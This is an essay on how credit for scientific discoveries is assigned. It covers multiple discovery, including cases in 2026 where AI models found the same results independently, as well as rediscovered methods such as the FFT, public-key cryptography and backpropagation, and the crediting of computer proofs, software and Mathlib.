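Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured that polynomial equations can describe every set of numbers that a computer program can list. If so, a procedure for Hilbert's problem would also solve problems that logicians already knew no program could solve. Davis proved something close to his conjecture, with one extra logical ingredient. Julia Robinson, working separately, showed that polynomial equations could describe exponentiation if they could describe even one relation that grows roughly exponentially. In 1959 Davis and Hilary Putnam proved Davis's conjecture for equations allowed to contain exponents, but they had to assume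 an unproved statement about prime numbers. They sent the proof to Robinson, who removed the assumption. The three published together in 1961.

After that, everybody in the field knew that the only missing piece was a relation of the kind Robinson had described. Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, found one in January 1970 by using the Fibonacci numbers and an idea from a new paper by Robinson. She wrote to tell him how pleased she was, and they later wrote papers together. Many authors called the result Matiyasevich's theorem at first, but he prefers DPRM, after all four contributors.

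Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich were probably nicer to each other than most, but the timing also helped. By 1970, the first three had spent years publishing their steps under their own names, so Matiyasevich could finish the proof without taking credit from them. Selberg's inequality, by contrast, was only about four months old when Erdős built on it. The remaining steps came within days of each other, and neither man had published his half. They didn't discuss credit until the proof was finished, when they already had something to fight over.

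### The cost of coming second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what usually happens to scientists who come second, to which famous quarrels are a poor guide. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers upload each structure to a public database around the time they submit the paper, and the database keeps it hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either version becomes public, neither can have copied it from the database. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. They counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner.

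The losers did much better than they would have under a winner-takes-all rule. They were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, though nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44 per cent of the combined total. Editors seem to cause most of this gap, because it shrinks to 4 per cent between papers in the same journal.

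Scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices on those teams received 34 per cent fewer.

These races are also good evidence for the Matthew effect, because both teams in each race had made the same discovery, which was not true of Lewontin and Hubby's papers. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent, less than the lab it had beaten.

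Scientists expect coming second to be much worse than it is. The economists Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. They also guessed that the loser would get 59 per cent fewer citations. This fear may itself do some harm. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a related study by Hill and Stein, in which scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their structures two months sooner and did significantly worse work.

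It isn't clear how far this carries over to mathematics. A second measurement of a protein helps to confirm the first, but a second proof adds little certainty if the first is correct, so whoever finishes second might get less credit. People can still learn something new from a different proof, though. Citations are also easier to split than other kinds of credit, since two papers on the same protein can both be cited, while a theorem usually gets one name.

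### Two papers, three hours apart

On the same day in 2026, a doctoral student and two professors separately submitted papers that proved the same theorem. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that both had worked with the same AI model, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from turning an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions, and both papers showed how to avoid these drawbacks.

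Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month. Ragavan, who had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before, ran the model in two-hour stretches, checked its progress after each and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used a UCLA system that gets AI models to propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas. Ananth and Sahai submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m., and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later.

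A friend of Ragavan's who was also Ananth's student noticed the overlap before either paper was public and put them in touch, and they have discussed merging the papers. A strict priority rule would instead give Ananth and Sahai all the credit for being three hours earlier.

Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent, who had helped found the modern study of the subject, had published essentially the same scheme with colleagues earlier that year, so they also had a claim to the credit. The new contribution was the proof that the scheme was secure enough. Broadbent told Scientific American that it felt as if researchers had handed the model the answer "on a silver platter".

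### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 two rival companies reached the same result with different models. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of *n* yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the values. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers used this proposal, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many other problems are hard too.

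Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a disproof first and Anthropic released its own later. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. The announcements came close together. Pearl's *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (2026) was already covering OpenAI's result at 8:13 pm Eastern time on 26 October, and the online page for Anthropic's paper is timestamped about five hours later.

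Anthropic may still have had the idea first. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. The paper describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, but the date doesn't show when its model found the argument. As with Newton and Leibniz, the order of discovery depends on private records.

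So far the companies have not fought over credit as Newton and Leibniz did, and other people are already earning some for explaining the result. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. They worked unpaid. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Computational Complexity advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. If later authors cite the version they learned from, O'Donnell will receive some citations that would otherwise have gone to the companies.

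### Do shared AI tools produce more multiples?

In Price's orchard model, apples stand for discoveries and hands for the researchers reaching for them, with an average of one hand per apple. If the average is *λ*, the share of picked apples with more than one hand on them is 1 − *λ*/(*e*^*λ* − 1). This share is 42 per cent when *λ* is 1 and 84 per cent when it is 3. AI tools make it easier to attempt a problem, so they should raise *λ*, and with it the share of discoveries that several researchers make independently.

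The men in the orchard also choose independently, but people who use the same model do not. From the day of its release, the model puts the same problems within reach of all its users and leaves the rest out of reach. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for an overlap, since "everybody has access to it".

Shared tools can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different models. But both companies try to solve famous open problems. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 of them earlier in October, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that these were under 10 per cent of the problems its AI was given, which implies more than 3,700 attempts. With lists that long, we should expect some overlap. On 23 November the two companies again published proofs of the same conjecture on the same day, this time with Anthropic first.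 The conjecture was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. After a first look, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques were similar, as he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI's result was slightly weaker than the one Anthropic had already published, which would be strange if OpenAI had copied it.

The evidence is still thin. These cases became news because they were coincidences, and a problem that only one group solved is less likely to be reported. Same-day publication also exaggerates how close together the discoveries were, since a company that has been polishing a proof for ten days has a strong reason to release it when a rival announces the same result. A better test would take a fixed list of problems and count how many were solved by two or more groups before any of those groups had published.

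## What happens when earlier work turns up after the credit has been given?

The two teams that solved the unclonable encryption problem found out about each other before either paper was public. Sometimes an earlier discovery becomes known only decades later, after colleagues have named the result and awarded the prizes. This happened with three of the most widely used methods in computing.

### The fast Fourier transform

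A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into waves of different frequencies. For *N* measurements *A*(0), …, *A*(*N* − 1), it consists of the *N* sums

*X*(*j*) = Σ *A*(*k*) *W*^(*jk*), where *W* = *e*^(2π*i*/*N*) and *k* runs from 0 to *N* − 1.

Each sum has *N* terms, so working them all out directly takes about *N*² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform saves most of this work by splitting the sums. If *N* is even, put the terms with even *k* in one group and those with odd *k* in another. Then

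*X*(*j*) = *E*(*j*) + *W*^*j* *O*(*j*),

where *E* and *O* are Fourier transforms of only *N*/2 measurements each. Those two take 2 × (*N*/2)² = *N*²/2 multiplications, and combining them takes another *N*, so a single split nearly halves the work. If *N* is a power of 2, the splitting can go on until every group has one measurement in it. That takes log₂ *N* rounds at about *N* multiplications each, or *N* log₂ *N* in all. For 1,024 measurements, it means about 10,000 multiplications instead of a million.

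James Cooley of IBM and the statistician John Tukey published the method in 1965 in *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*. The paper treats the general case, in which *N* is a product of factors *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and the method takes *N*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …) operations.

Carl Friedrich Gauss had used the same trick in about 1805 to work out the orbits of asteroids. In one example he had 12 observations. Since 12 is 3 × 4, the formula gives 12 × (3 + 4) = 84 multiplications instead of 144. Gauss remarked that the method made the arithmetic less tedious. He also saw that the groups could be split again, but he didn't work out how the saving grows with *N*. He never published the method. His editors printed it in 1866, eleven years after he died, in Latin and in his own notation.

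In *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (1987), Cooley recalls that the historian Herman Goldstine pointed him to the passage by Gauss. Cooley couldn't read the Latin and put it aside for his retirement. Michael Heideman, Don Johnson and Sidney Burrus had it translated, and in 1984 they showed that Gauss's method was equivalent to Cooley and Tukey's.

Other people had found or used versions of the fast Fourier transform before Cooley and Tukey published theirs in 1965. In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos reported that their method took 10 minutes by hand for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. If the time had grown with the square of the number of coefficients, the larger job would have taken 640 minutes. They mentioned only that one could apply the reduction "twice or three times", which is all that anyone with a desk calculator would have wanted, and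 few specialists in numerical methods read their journal. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographer, wrote a program from their paper but didn't publish it because he only wanted to analyse his data. Cooley's own thesis adviser, L. H. Thomas, had done a large calculation in 1948 with a related method he found in the library.

Despite this, most people still call it the Cooley–Tukey algorithm. Cooley thought this was because most people had first seen it in his paper with Tukey, and perhaps also because the names were fun to garble, as in "Cool-Turkey". The two had also acknowledged earlier work. When an IBM patent lawyer asked whether the idea was new, Tukey directed Cooley to earlier work that included a closely related method I. J. Good had published in 1958, and their paper cites Good.

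Richard Garwin, a physicist and contemporary of Cooley and Tukey, may have lost the most credit. He heard about the idea for the fast Fourier transform from Tukey at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers and wanted it for detecting Soviet nuclear tests, but he told Cooley he needed it to study a helium crystal. Cooley gave the job low priority, and Garwin kept telephoning until he wrote the program. Garwin then told everyone he knew about the algorithm. In a footnote to their 1965 paper, Cooley and Tukey thanked him for his "essential role in communication and encouragement".

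### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, often by courier. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that they didn't have to. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came from a wartime Bell Telephone report by an unknown author, in which the person receiving a call hides it by adding noise to the line and then subtracts the noise.

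In January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible for written messages. The recipient chooses a random number, disguises it by looking it up in a huge table, and sends the result. The sender uses that result and a second table to encipher the message, and the recipient deciphers it with the original number and a third table. The message stays secret even if an eavesdropper has all three tables, as long as searching them backwards would take too long. The tables would be impossibly large, so Ellis had proved only that a solution could exist.

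His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical one. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) has the recipient choose two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and send out their product *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N* and transmits the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *P* = 5 and *Q* = 7, then *N* = 35, and a message of 2 is sent as 18, the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 35. Someone who knows the two primes can work out which powers undo this. Here, 18⁵ leaves 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves 2 when divided by 5, so the message was 2. Anybody else would first have to factorise *N*, which is hard when the primes are hundreds of digits long. The RSA algorithm, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, allows other exponents in place of *N*, so Cocks's scheme is a special case of it.

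GCHQ's third claim is less certain. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while communicating in public. Both know a number *x* and a modulus *q*. One picks a secret *a* and sends *x*^*a*, the other picks a secret *b* and sends *x*^*b*, and both can then calculate *x*^(*ab*), always keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. Several accounts, including Schneier (1998), *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, date Malcolm Williamson's discovery of something very similar at GCHQ to 1974. But Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a different scheme, in which the message itself passes between the two people three times. The simpler exchange appears in Williamson (1976), *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's full paper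 came out. Williamson may have thought of it long before he wrote it down, but the evidence for this is Ellis's statement that he did.

Schneier argued that GCHQ had the mathematics but didn't understand its use, since the agency didn't see it as a way to distribute keys and never thought of digital signatures. He seems to be wrong about the keys, because Ellis had already mentioned setting them remotely as a very profitable use in his 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. Schneier has a better case on signatures, which Ellis doesn't mention in his history. GCHQ's researchers also had less faith in the idea than the academics did. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He estimated that a small computer would need about five minutes to agree on a key.

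GCHQ revealed the work in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. Wayner (1997), in *NY Times on history of public key crypto*, reported the reactions of the people involved. Williamson had felt bad when others found the solution, but accepted this as a condition of working for the government, and Hellman took the same view. Diffie recalled Ellis telling him years earlier, "You did much more with this than we did." The head of the company that held the RSA patent said the news would not affect its business, because patent law rewards inventors for disclosing what they know.

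The GCHQ men eventually received some credit, and no one else lost theirs. In 2010 the IEEE, an engineering society, awarded a medal to Diffie, Hellman and their collaborator Ralph Merkle "for the invention of public key cryptography" (IEEE, 2010). Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, notes that the IEEE also honoured Ellis, Cocks and Williamson that year. ETHW's proposal for that honour is titled *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, which credits them with the same invention. Diffie and Hellman later won the 2015 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the algorithms kept their names.

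### Backpropagation

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. This requires knowing how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million runs of the network.

Backpropagation gets all million answers from one run forwards and one backwards. If a unit's value *x*₁ affects *x*₂, which affects *x*₃, and so on up to the error *E*, then by the chain rule

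d*E*/d*x*₁ = d*E*/d*x*₂ × d*x*₂/d*x*₁.

The calculation starts at the error and moves backwards, so d*E*/d*x*₂ is already known when it is needed. When a unit feeds several others, the calculation adds up their contributions.

Control engineers worked out versions of backpropagation in the early 1960s to find the best path for a moving system. Seppo Linnainmaa gave the efficient general method, with computer code, in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and as *Who invented backpropagation?* notes, he didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying the method to them in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but had trouble publishing the idea until about 1982. David Rumelhart rediscovered the method that year and published it in *Nature* in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, after which it became popular.

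According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Linnainmaa has only priority, Rumelhart has only paternity, and Werbos has both. The essay concludes that scientific credit usually goes to "the last re-inventor" of an idea.

The early neural network researchers missed it for reasons that are less clear. The essay suggests that they may have had bad luck, or that they may have thought of neurons as switches that are either on or off. A switch's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative doesn't help in deciding how to change a weight. The 1986 paper used smooth units instead. It also showed that units in the middle layers could learn useful features that nobody had programmed in, a subject Linnainmaa's thesis didn't address.

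### Schmidhuber's objections

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has spent years arguing that the best-known figures in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) take credit for other people's ideas. He concedes that he may appear to have a conflict of interest, because his histories of the field prominently feature his own team's work.

In 2015 Jürgen Schmidhuber published *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, about a review of deep learning that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had written for *Nature*. He objected that they cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others, but not its inventors. The review did cite Werbos's thesis and state that several groups had found the method independently, but it left out Linnainmaa and the control engineers.

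When the three authors won the 2018 Turing Award, Schmidhuber made similar complaints at greater length. He argued that much of the work behind the award relied on other researchers' methods, including those of Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Ukraine in the 1960s. But the award citation credited Hinton with showing that backpropagation lets networks form their own internal representations of data, not with inventing backpropagation.

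Hinton drew the same distinction. In a reply to a later complaint, quoted by Synced (2020), he called press reports that he had invented backpropagation "completely wrong" and said he had received too much credit for it. He also admitted that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors in 1986 because they didn't know the history. He did claim to have demonstrated clearly that the method could learn interesting representations, which made it popular. LeCun was less conciliatory, and told *The New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he didn't deserve.

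The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded to Hinton and John Hopfield, set off another dispute over credit. Hopfield was honoured for a 1982 network that stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. Schmidhuber pointed out that Shun-ichi Amari had published a network with essentially the same learning rule in 1972. Hopfield's defenders can reply that he analysed his network with an energy function taken from the physics of magnets, and that this analysis drew many physicists into the field.

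Schmidhuber also claims to have published an early version of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. For each word, a Transformer compares a query *q* with a key *k*ᵢ for every word it has read, and uses the matches to decide how much of each word's value *v*ᵢ to take. In the simplest version the output is Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*q*), which equals (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*. The part in brackets is a matrix to which each word adds one term, and in 1991 Schmidhuber published a network that builds up its weights this way. So he has a good claim to the simple version, but the 2017 design rescales the matches in a way that breaks this equality. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier takes his precedents seriously but credits the 2017 paper with combining components in a way that suited the hardware and worked on real text.

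### Three ways to be first

People who argue about these cases tend to use one of three standards, and the standards pick different winners.

| Standard | Fast Fourier transform | Public-key cryptography | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to find it | Gauss, about 1805 | Ellis for the idea, Cocks for RSA; unclear for key exchange | Control engineers, or Linnainmaa for the general method |
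| First to publish it | Gauss, in 1866 | Diffie and Hellman; Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | Linnainmaa, or Werbos for neural networks |
| First to get others to use it | Cooley and Tukey, with Garwin | The same five people, with Merkle | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams |

In each case, most of the credit went to the people in the bottom row. But these cases became famous because somebody had been overlooked, so we can't use them to estimate how often the first discoverer also gets the credit.

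Rewarding whoever found something first ignores fame and salesmanship, which is the best argument for doing it. But the evidence is often private, as with Williamson, and a secret discovery is no use to outsiders. It is also hard to say when two people have found the same thing. If Linnainmaa gets credit for backpropagation because his work on rounding errors used the same mathematics, then the control engineers have a claim as well, and the same reasoning could extend credit to Leibniz for the chain rule.

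Publication dates are easier to check, and rewarding publication encourages people to share what they know. This standard gives a clear answer for cryptography. For the other two methods, it favours a posthumous text in Latin and a student thesis in Finnish, which technically disclosed the ideas but reached almost none of the people who could have used them. (Something similar has happened recently with problems posed by Paul Erdős, where people found earlier solutions only after announcements that AI had solved them.)

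Rewarding the people who got others to use a method ties credit to the method's actual effects. Without Cocks, the public would still have had RSA in 1977. But the famous names may not have been essential either. Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, devised a fast Fourier transform at almost the same time as Cooley and Tukey, and both LeCun and David Parker described forms of backpropagation in 1985. This standard also gives authors less reason to search the literature, since someone who never finds the earlier work can still get the credit for it. Applied consistently, it would also give IBM a good deal of credit for the fast Fourier transform, because the company bought full-page advertisements for it in *Scientific American*.

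The three standards conflict much less over citations than over prizes. An author who learns of an earlier source can cite it in the next paper and still take credit for making the method popular. Cooley did this, and he also published a correction to his own history when he found he had misread where Lanczos got the idea. Schmidhuber's complaint is therefore stronger against reviews written after the history was known than against the 1986 paper. Prizes are harder to correct; the Nobel rules, for example, allow at most three winners and no appeals.

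## How have computers, software and data been credited?

Most people who use the fast Fourier transform today call a function from a software library. They have read neither Gauss nor Cooley and Tukey, and their papers may not mention whoever wrote the function. In mathematics, the question of how much credit programs and programmers deserve became hard to ignore in 1976, when a computer did a large part of the proof of the four colour theorem.

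### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never matched. If he was wrong, there is a map with as few countries as possible that needs a fifth colour. Some clusters of countries, which mathematicians call reducible, can't appear in that map, because anyone who had coloured the rest of it with four colours could also colour the cluster, perhaps after swapping some colours outside it. If every map had to contain a cluster from some list of reducible ones, no map could need a fifth colour.

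The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch devised a systematic way to look for such a list. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*. If three countries meet at every corner, and the outside counts as a country, the charges add up to 12. Charge is then moved between nearby countries according to fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. Only certain arrangements of countries around it allow that, and those arrangements make up the list. In the 1960s Heesch and Karl Dürre began to test clusters by computer.

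As a student in Kiel, Wolfgang Haken had heard Heesch lecture. At the University of Illinois, he and Kenneth Appel spent years adjusting the rules for moving charge until every cluster on their list was small enough to test. The largest were surrounded by rings of 14 countries, and such a ring has 199,291 colourings, not counting those that only rename the colours. John Koch, a graduate student in computer science, wrote programs to do the testing, which took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

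The proof of the four-colour theorem was published in two parts in 1977. Appel and Haken wrote the first, on the list of configurations, and wrote the second, on the computer tests, with Koch. Heesch was cited but was not an author. Only Appel and Haken received the 1979 Fulkerson Prize for the proof, which is now called the Appel–Haken proof.

In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to check the proof, gave up, and made a simpler one by the same general method, with 633 clusters instead of more than 1,400. Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, then checked a complete version in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. They are all well known for this work, but nobody renamed the theorem after them. As with the Poincaré conjecture, the people who made the proof easier to trust received separate and lesser credit.

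### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent (π/√18). In 1953 László Fejes Tóth described a possible way to reduce the problem to a finite calculation. Thomas Hales finished such a calculation in 1998 with the help of his doctoral student Samuel Ferguson. They narrowed the possible counterexamples to about 5,000 arrangements of spheres around a central one, and ruled these out by solving roughly 100,000 optimisation problems by computer.

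Twelve referees spent years on the proof and reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it, but they couldn't check all the computer work. The *Annals of Mathematics* published a version in 2005 under Hales's name alone. Ferguson was the sole author of one part of the longer version, which another journal published in 2006, and he and Hales received the Fulkerson Prize in 2009. Ferguson received more credit than Koch, perhaps because his part was a piece of mathematics with its own title.

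Hales wanted certainty, so he started a project to check his whole proof with proof assistants. The project finished in 2014. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. The paper, published in 2017, has 22 authors, including John Harrison, who created the proof assistant HOL Light, and Tobias Nipkow, one of the main developers of another, Isabelle. Both had also contributed to the formal proof itself, so their authorship wasn't credit for supplying a tool. The many other people who had worked on the two programs were not authors.

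### Programs that find the argument

In these cases, the papers describe the programs, and credit goes to the people who planned the proof, wrote the code or ran it. This practice is easy to defend when a program only carries out a plan. Appel, Haken and Koch knew what it would mean for a cluster to pass the test, and the computer checked cases that would have taken them lifetimes to check by hand.

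The Robbins problem is a harder test. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and *n*(*x*) for "not *x*". Two of the equations state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the problem and gave it to students and visitors, but none of them solved it. Steve Winker, who worked with the automated reasoning group at Argonne National Laboratory, later proved that it would be enough to find two elements *c* and *d* for which *n*(*c* + *d*) = *n*(*c*).

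William McCune, also at Argonne, had written a program called EQP that derives new equations from given ones by substituting equal expressions for each other. In October 1996, after about eight days of computing, it derived Winker's condition from Robbins's three equations. McCune published the solution the next year as sole author and wrote in the abstract that EQP had found the proof automatically.

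No person had thought of that chain of equations before the program produced it. McCune still had a good claim to the credit, because he had written EQP and chosen the settings that kept its search manageable, with a goal that Winker had given him. But these are mostly reasons to credit a tool's maker, and McCune was both its maker and its user. If a student had borrowed EQP and typed in the three equations, it would seem wrong to give the student all the credit for solving a sixty-year-old problem, but the earlier cases don't settle how to divide it.

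The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has long listed his computer as an author on papers, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. The name is Hebrew for 3B1, the AT&T model he used in the 1980s. He meant this partly as a joke and partly as a serious argument that computers deserve credit for what they do. Ekhad is the only author listed on some papers, including a very short 1990 proof of a classical identity.

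Many of these proofs use a method that Zeilberger developed with Herbert Wilf. To show that a sum of terms *F*(*n*, *k*) over all *k* is the same for every *n*, the program looks for a second function *G* with

*F*(*n* + 1, *k*) − *F*(*n*, *k*) = *G*(*n*, *k* + 1) − *G*(*n*, *k*).

When you add this up over all *k*, the terms on the right cancel in pairs, so the sum doesn't change as *n* grows. For example, let *F*(*n*, *k*) be the chance of getting exactly *k* heads in *n* coin tosses. Then *G*(*n*, *k*) = −½*F*(*n*, *k* − 1) works, and a reader can confirm it with a line of algebra without knowing how anyone found it.

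Doron Zeilberger lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, but prizes still go to people. He and Herbert Wilf won a Steele Prize in 1998 for their method of proving identities by computer. Zeilberger writes his programs in Maple, a commercial algebra system whose programmers aren't listed as co-authors. Most mathematicians haven't listed their computers as authors, and journals later excluded AI systems from authorship too, giving accountability as one reason.

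Prize committees have had to consider programs, mainly to judge whether a proof was sound. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread about proofs written by AI, the mathematician Timothy Chow recalled serving on a committee that considered a proof of a counting formula, the *q*-TSPP conjecture. The proof depended on a notebook for the commercial program Mathematica, and Chow had to email one of the authors for a missing component. The committee worried about this but still awarded the prize to Christoph Koutschan, Manuel Kauers and Zeilberger.

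### Software in the reference list

Software usually does routine work, such as fitting a curve, aligning DNA sequences or drawing graphs, and rarely solves a famous problem. Whether its developers get any credit for the routine work depends on whether a sentence in the methods section mentions the software.

In *Software in the Scientific Literature* (2016), James Howison and Julia Bullard measured how researchers mention software. They read a random sample of 90 biology articles and found 286 mentions. Only 37 per cent (31 to 43 per cent, allowing for sampling error) had an entry in the reference list. The rest were informal, such as a program's name in running text, or a name followed by the manufacturer's city in brackets, as is done for chemicals. Readers could seldom tell from an informal mention who wrote the software. Formal citations often pointed to a paper about the program and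 gave no version number. If three people published a paper on a program in 2005 and forty others have rewritten it since, each new citation of that paper credits only the original three.

In the same year, a working group led by Arfon Smith, Daniel Katz and Kyle Niemeyer published the *Software Citation Principles*. The group recommended that authors cite software in the reference list on the same basis as papers and books. The citation should credit all the contributors and identify the exact version, with a permanent identifier where possible. The group let authors decide which software was important enough to cite, so an author who leaves out a graph-drawing library may still have followed the principles.

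In *Understanding Progress in Software Citation* (2022), Caifan Du, Howison and two colleagues checked whether software citation had improved, using articles about COVID-19 and other coronaviruses. Authors gave version numbers more often than in the earlier sample of biology articles from before 2016, and more of the software was open and easy to find. But informal mentions without enough information to credit the software's authors were still common, and users often did not follow a project's instructions for citing it. The two samples are different enough that small changes between them mean little, but there is no sign that the principles quickly solved the problem of credit.

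Software is hard to credit partly because it is hard to count, even when people mention it. For *Credit Lost* (2020), a study of astronomy papers, Daina Bouquin and colleagues had to search for 410 different names to cover nine packages. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, founded in 2016, gets round this by publishing short papers about programs, which give others a title and an author list to cite. This is a sensible workaround, but people who have already written a useful program must also write a paper to be credited in the usual way.

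### What Mathlib's maintainers lose

Missing citations can make it harder to get funding for software. In April 2019 astronomers released the first image of a black hole, made with the help of open-source Python libraries. Anna Nowogrodzki reported in *Nature* that five days later the US National Science Foundation rejected a proposal to support that software, on the grounds that it lacked sufficient impact. Better citation might not have changed the decision, but it would have made the claim harder to defend. Ole Tange, who maintains a program called GNU Parallel, has made it show users a notice asking for a citation. He explains that citations help fund the work, and users who would rather not cite the program can pay 10,000 euros instead.

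Mathlib, the shared library for Lean, has unusually good records of who contributed what. Each file begins with a list of authors, and the version history shows who wrote and approved every change. Papers that use the library seldom include these details. The standard reference for Mathlib is a 2020 paper credited to "The mathlib Community". This treats several hundred contributors equally, but a citation to the paper adds nothing to any individual's citation count.

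A doctoral student might spend six months adding part of probability theory to Mathlib, and someone else might then use it to prove a new theorem in a week. The theorem goes on its author's list of publications, while the student's name goes at the top of some files that a hiring committee won't open. Maintainers are in a worse position, because much of their work is reviewing other people's code and asking for changes. If a reviewer persuades a contributor to state a definition more generally, and this saves a hundred later users a day each, the reviewer may still not be listed as an author of the file.

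Definitions are a large part of what Mathlib offers. In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers argued that people who build up a theory in the library also build a shared understanding of why its definitions take the form they do and what problems the alternatives would have caused. An AI system might produce a thousand tidy proofs from an awkward definition without noticing that the definition was causing the same inconvenience in all of them. A program can list the definitions a proof uses and count the uses, but the count doesn't show whether a definition took an afternoon or two years of argument, so it would be a poor way to reward the maintainers.

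Some of the damage is avoidable. A specialised journal, *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, now publishes work of this kind, and papers can name the particular files they depend on most. But maintenance rarely leads to a paper. Someone has to repair old proofs when a new version of Lean breaks them, and users tend to notice this work only when it isn't done.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

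Hill and Stein drew the 1,611 races they studied from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven structures. Each entry gives the positions of a molecule's atoms. Researchers usually find these positions by firing X-rays at crystals or by imaging frozen molecules with electrons, and a difficult protein can take years.

In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI company, showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict many proteins' structures from their amino acid sequences about as accurately as experiments could measure them. The program compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms. Two positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network, trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, uses such clues to predict the protein's shape. DeepMind demonstrated this in CASP, a contest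 that John Moult and colleagues founded in 1994, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet released.

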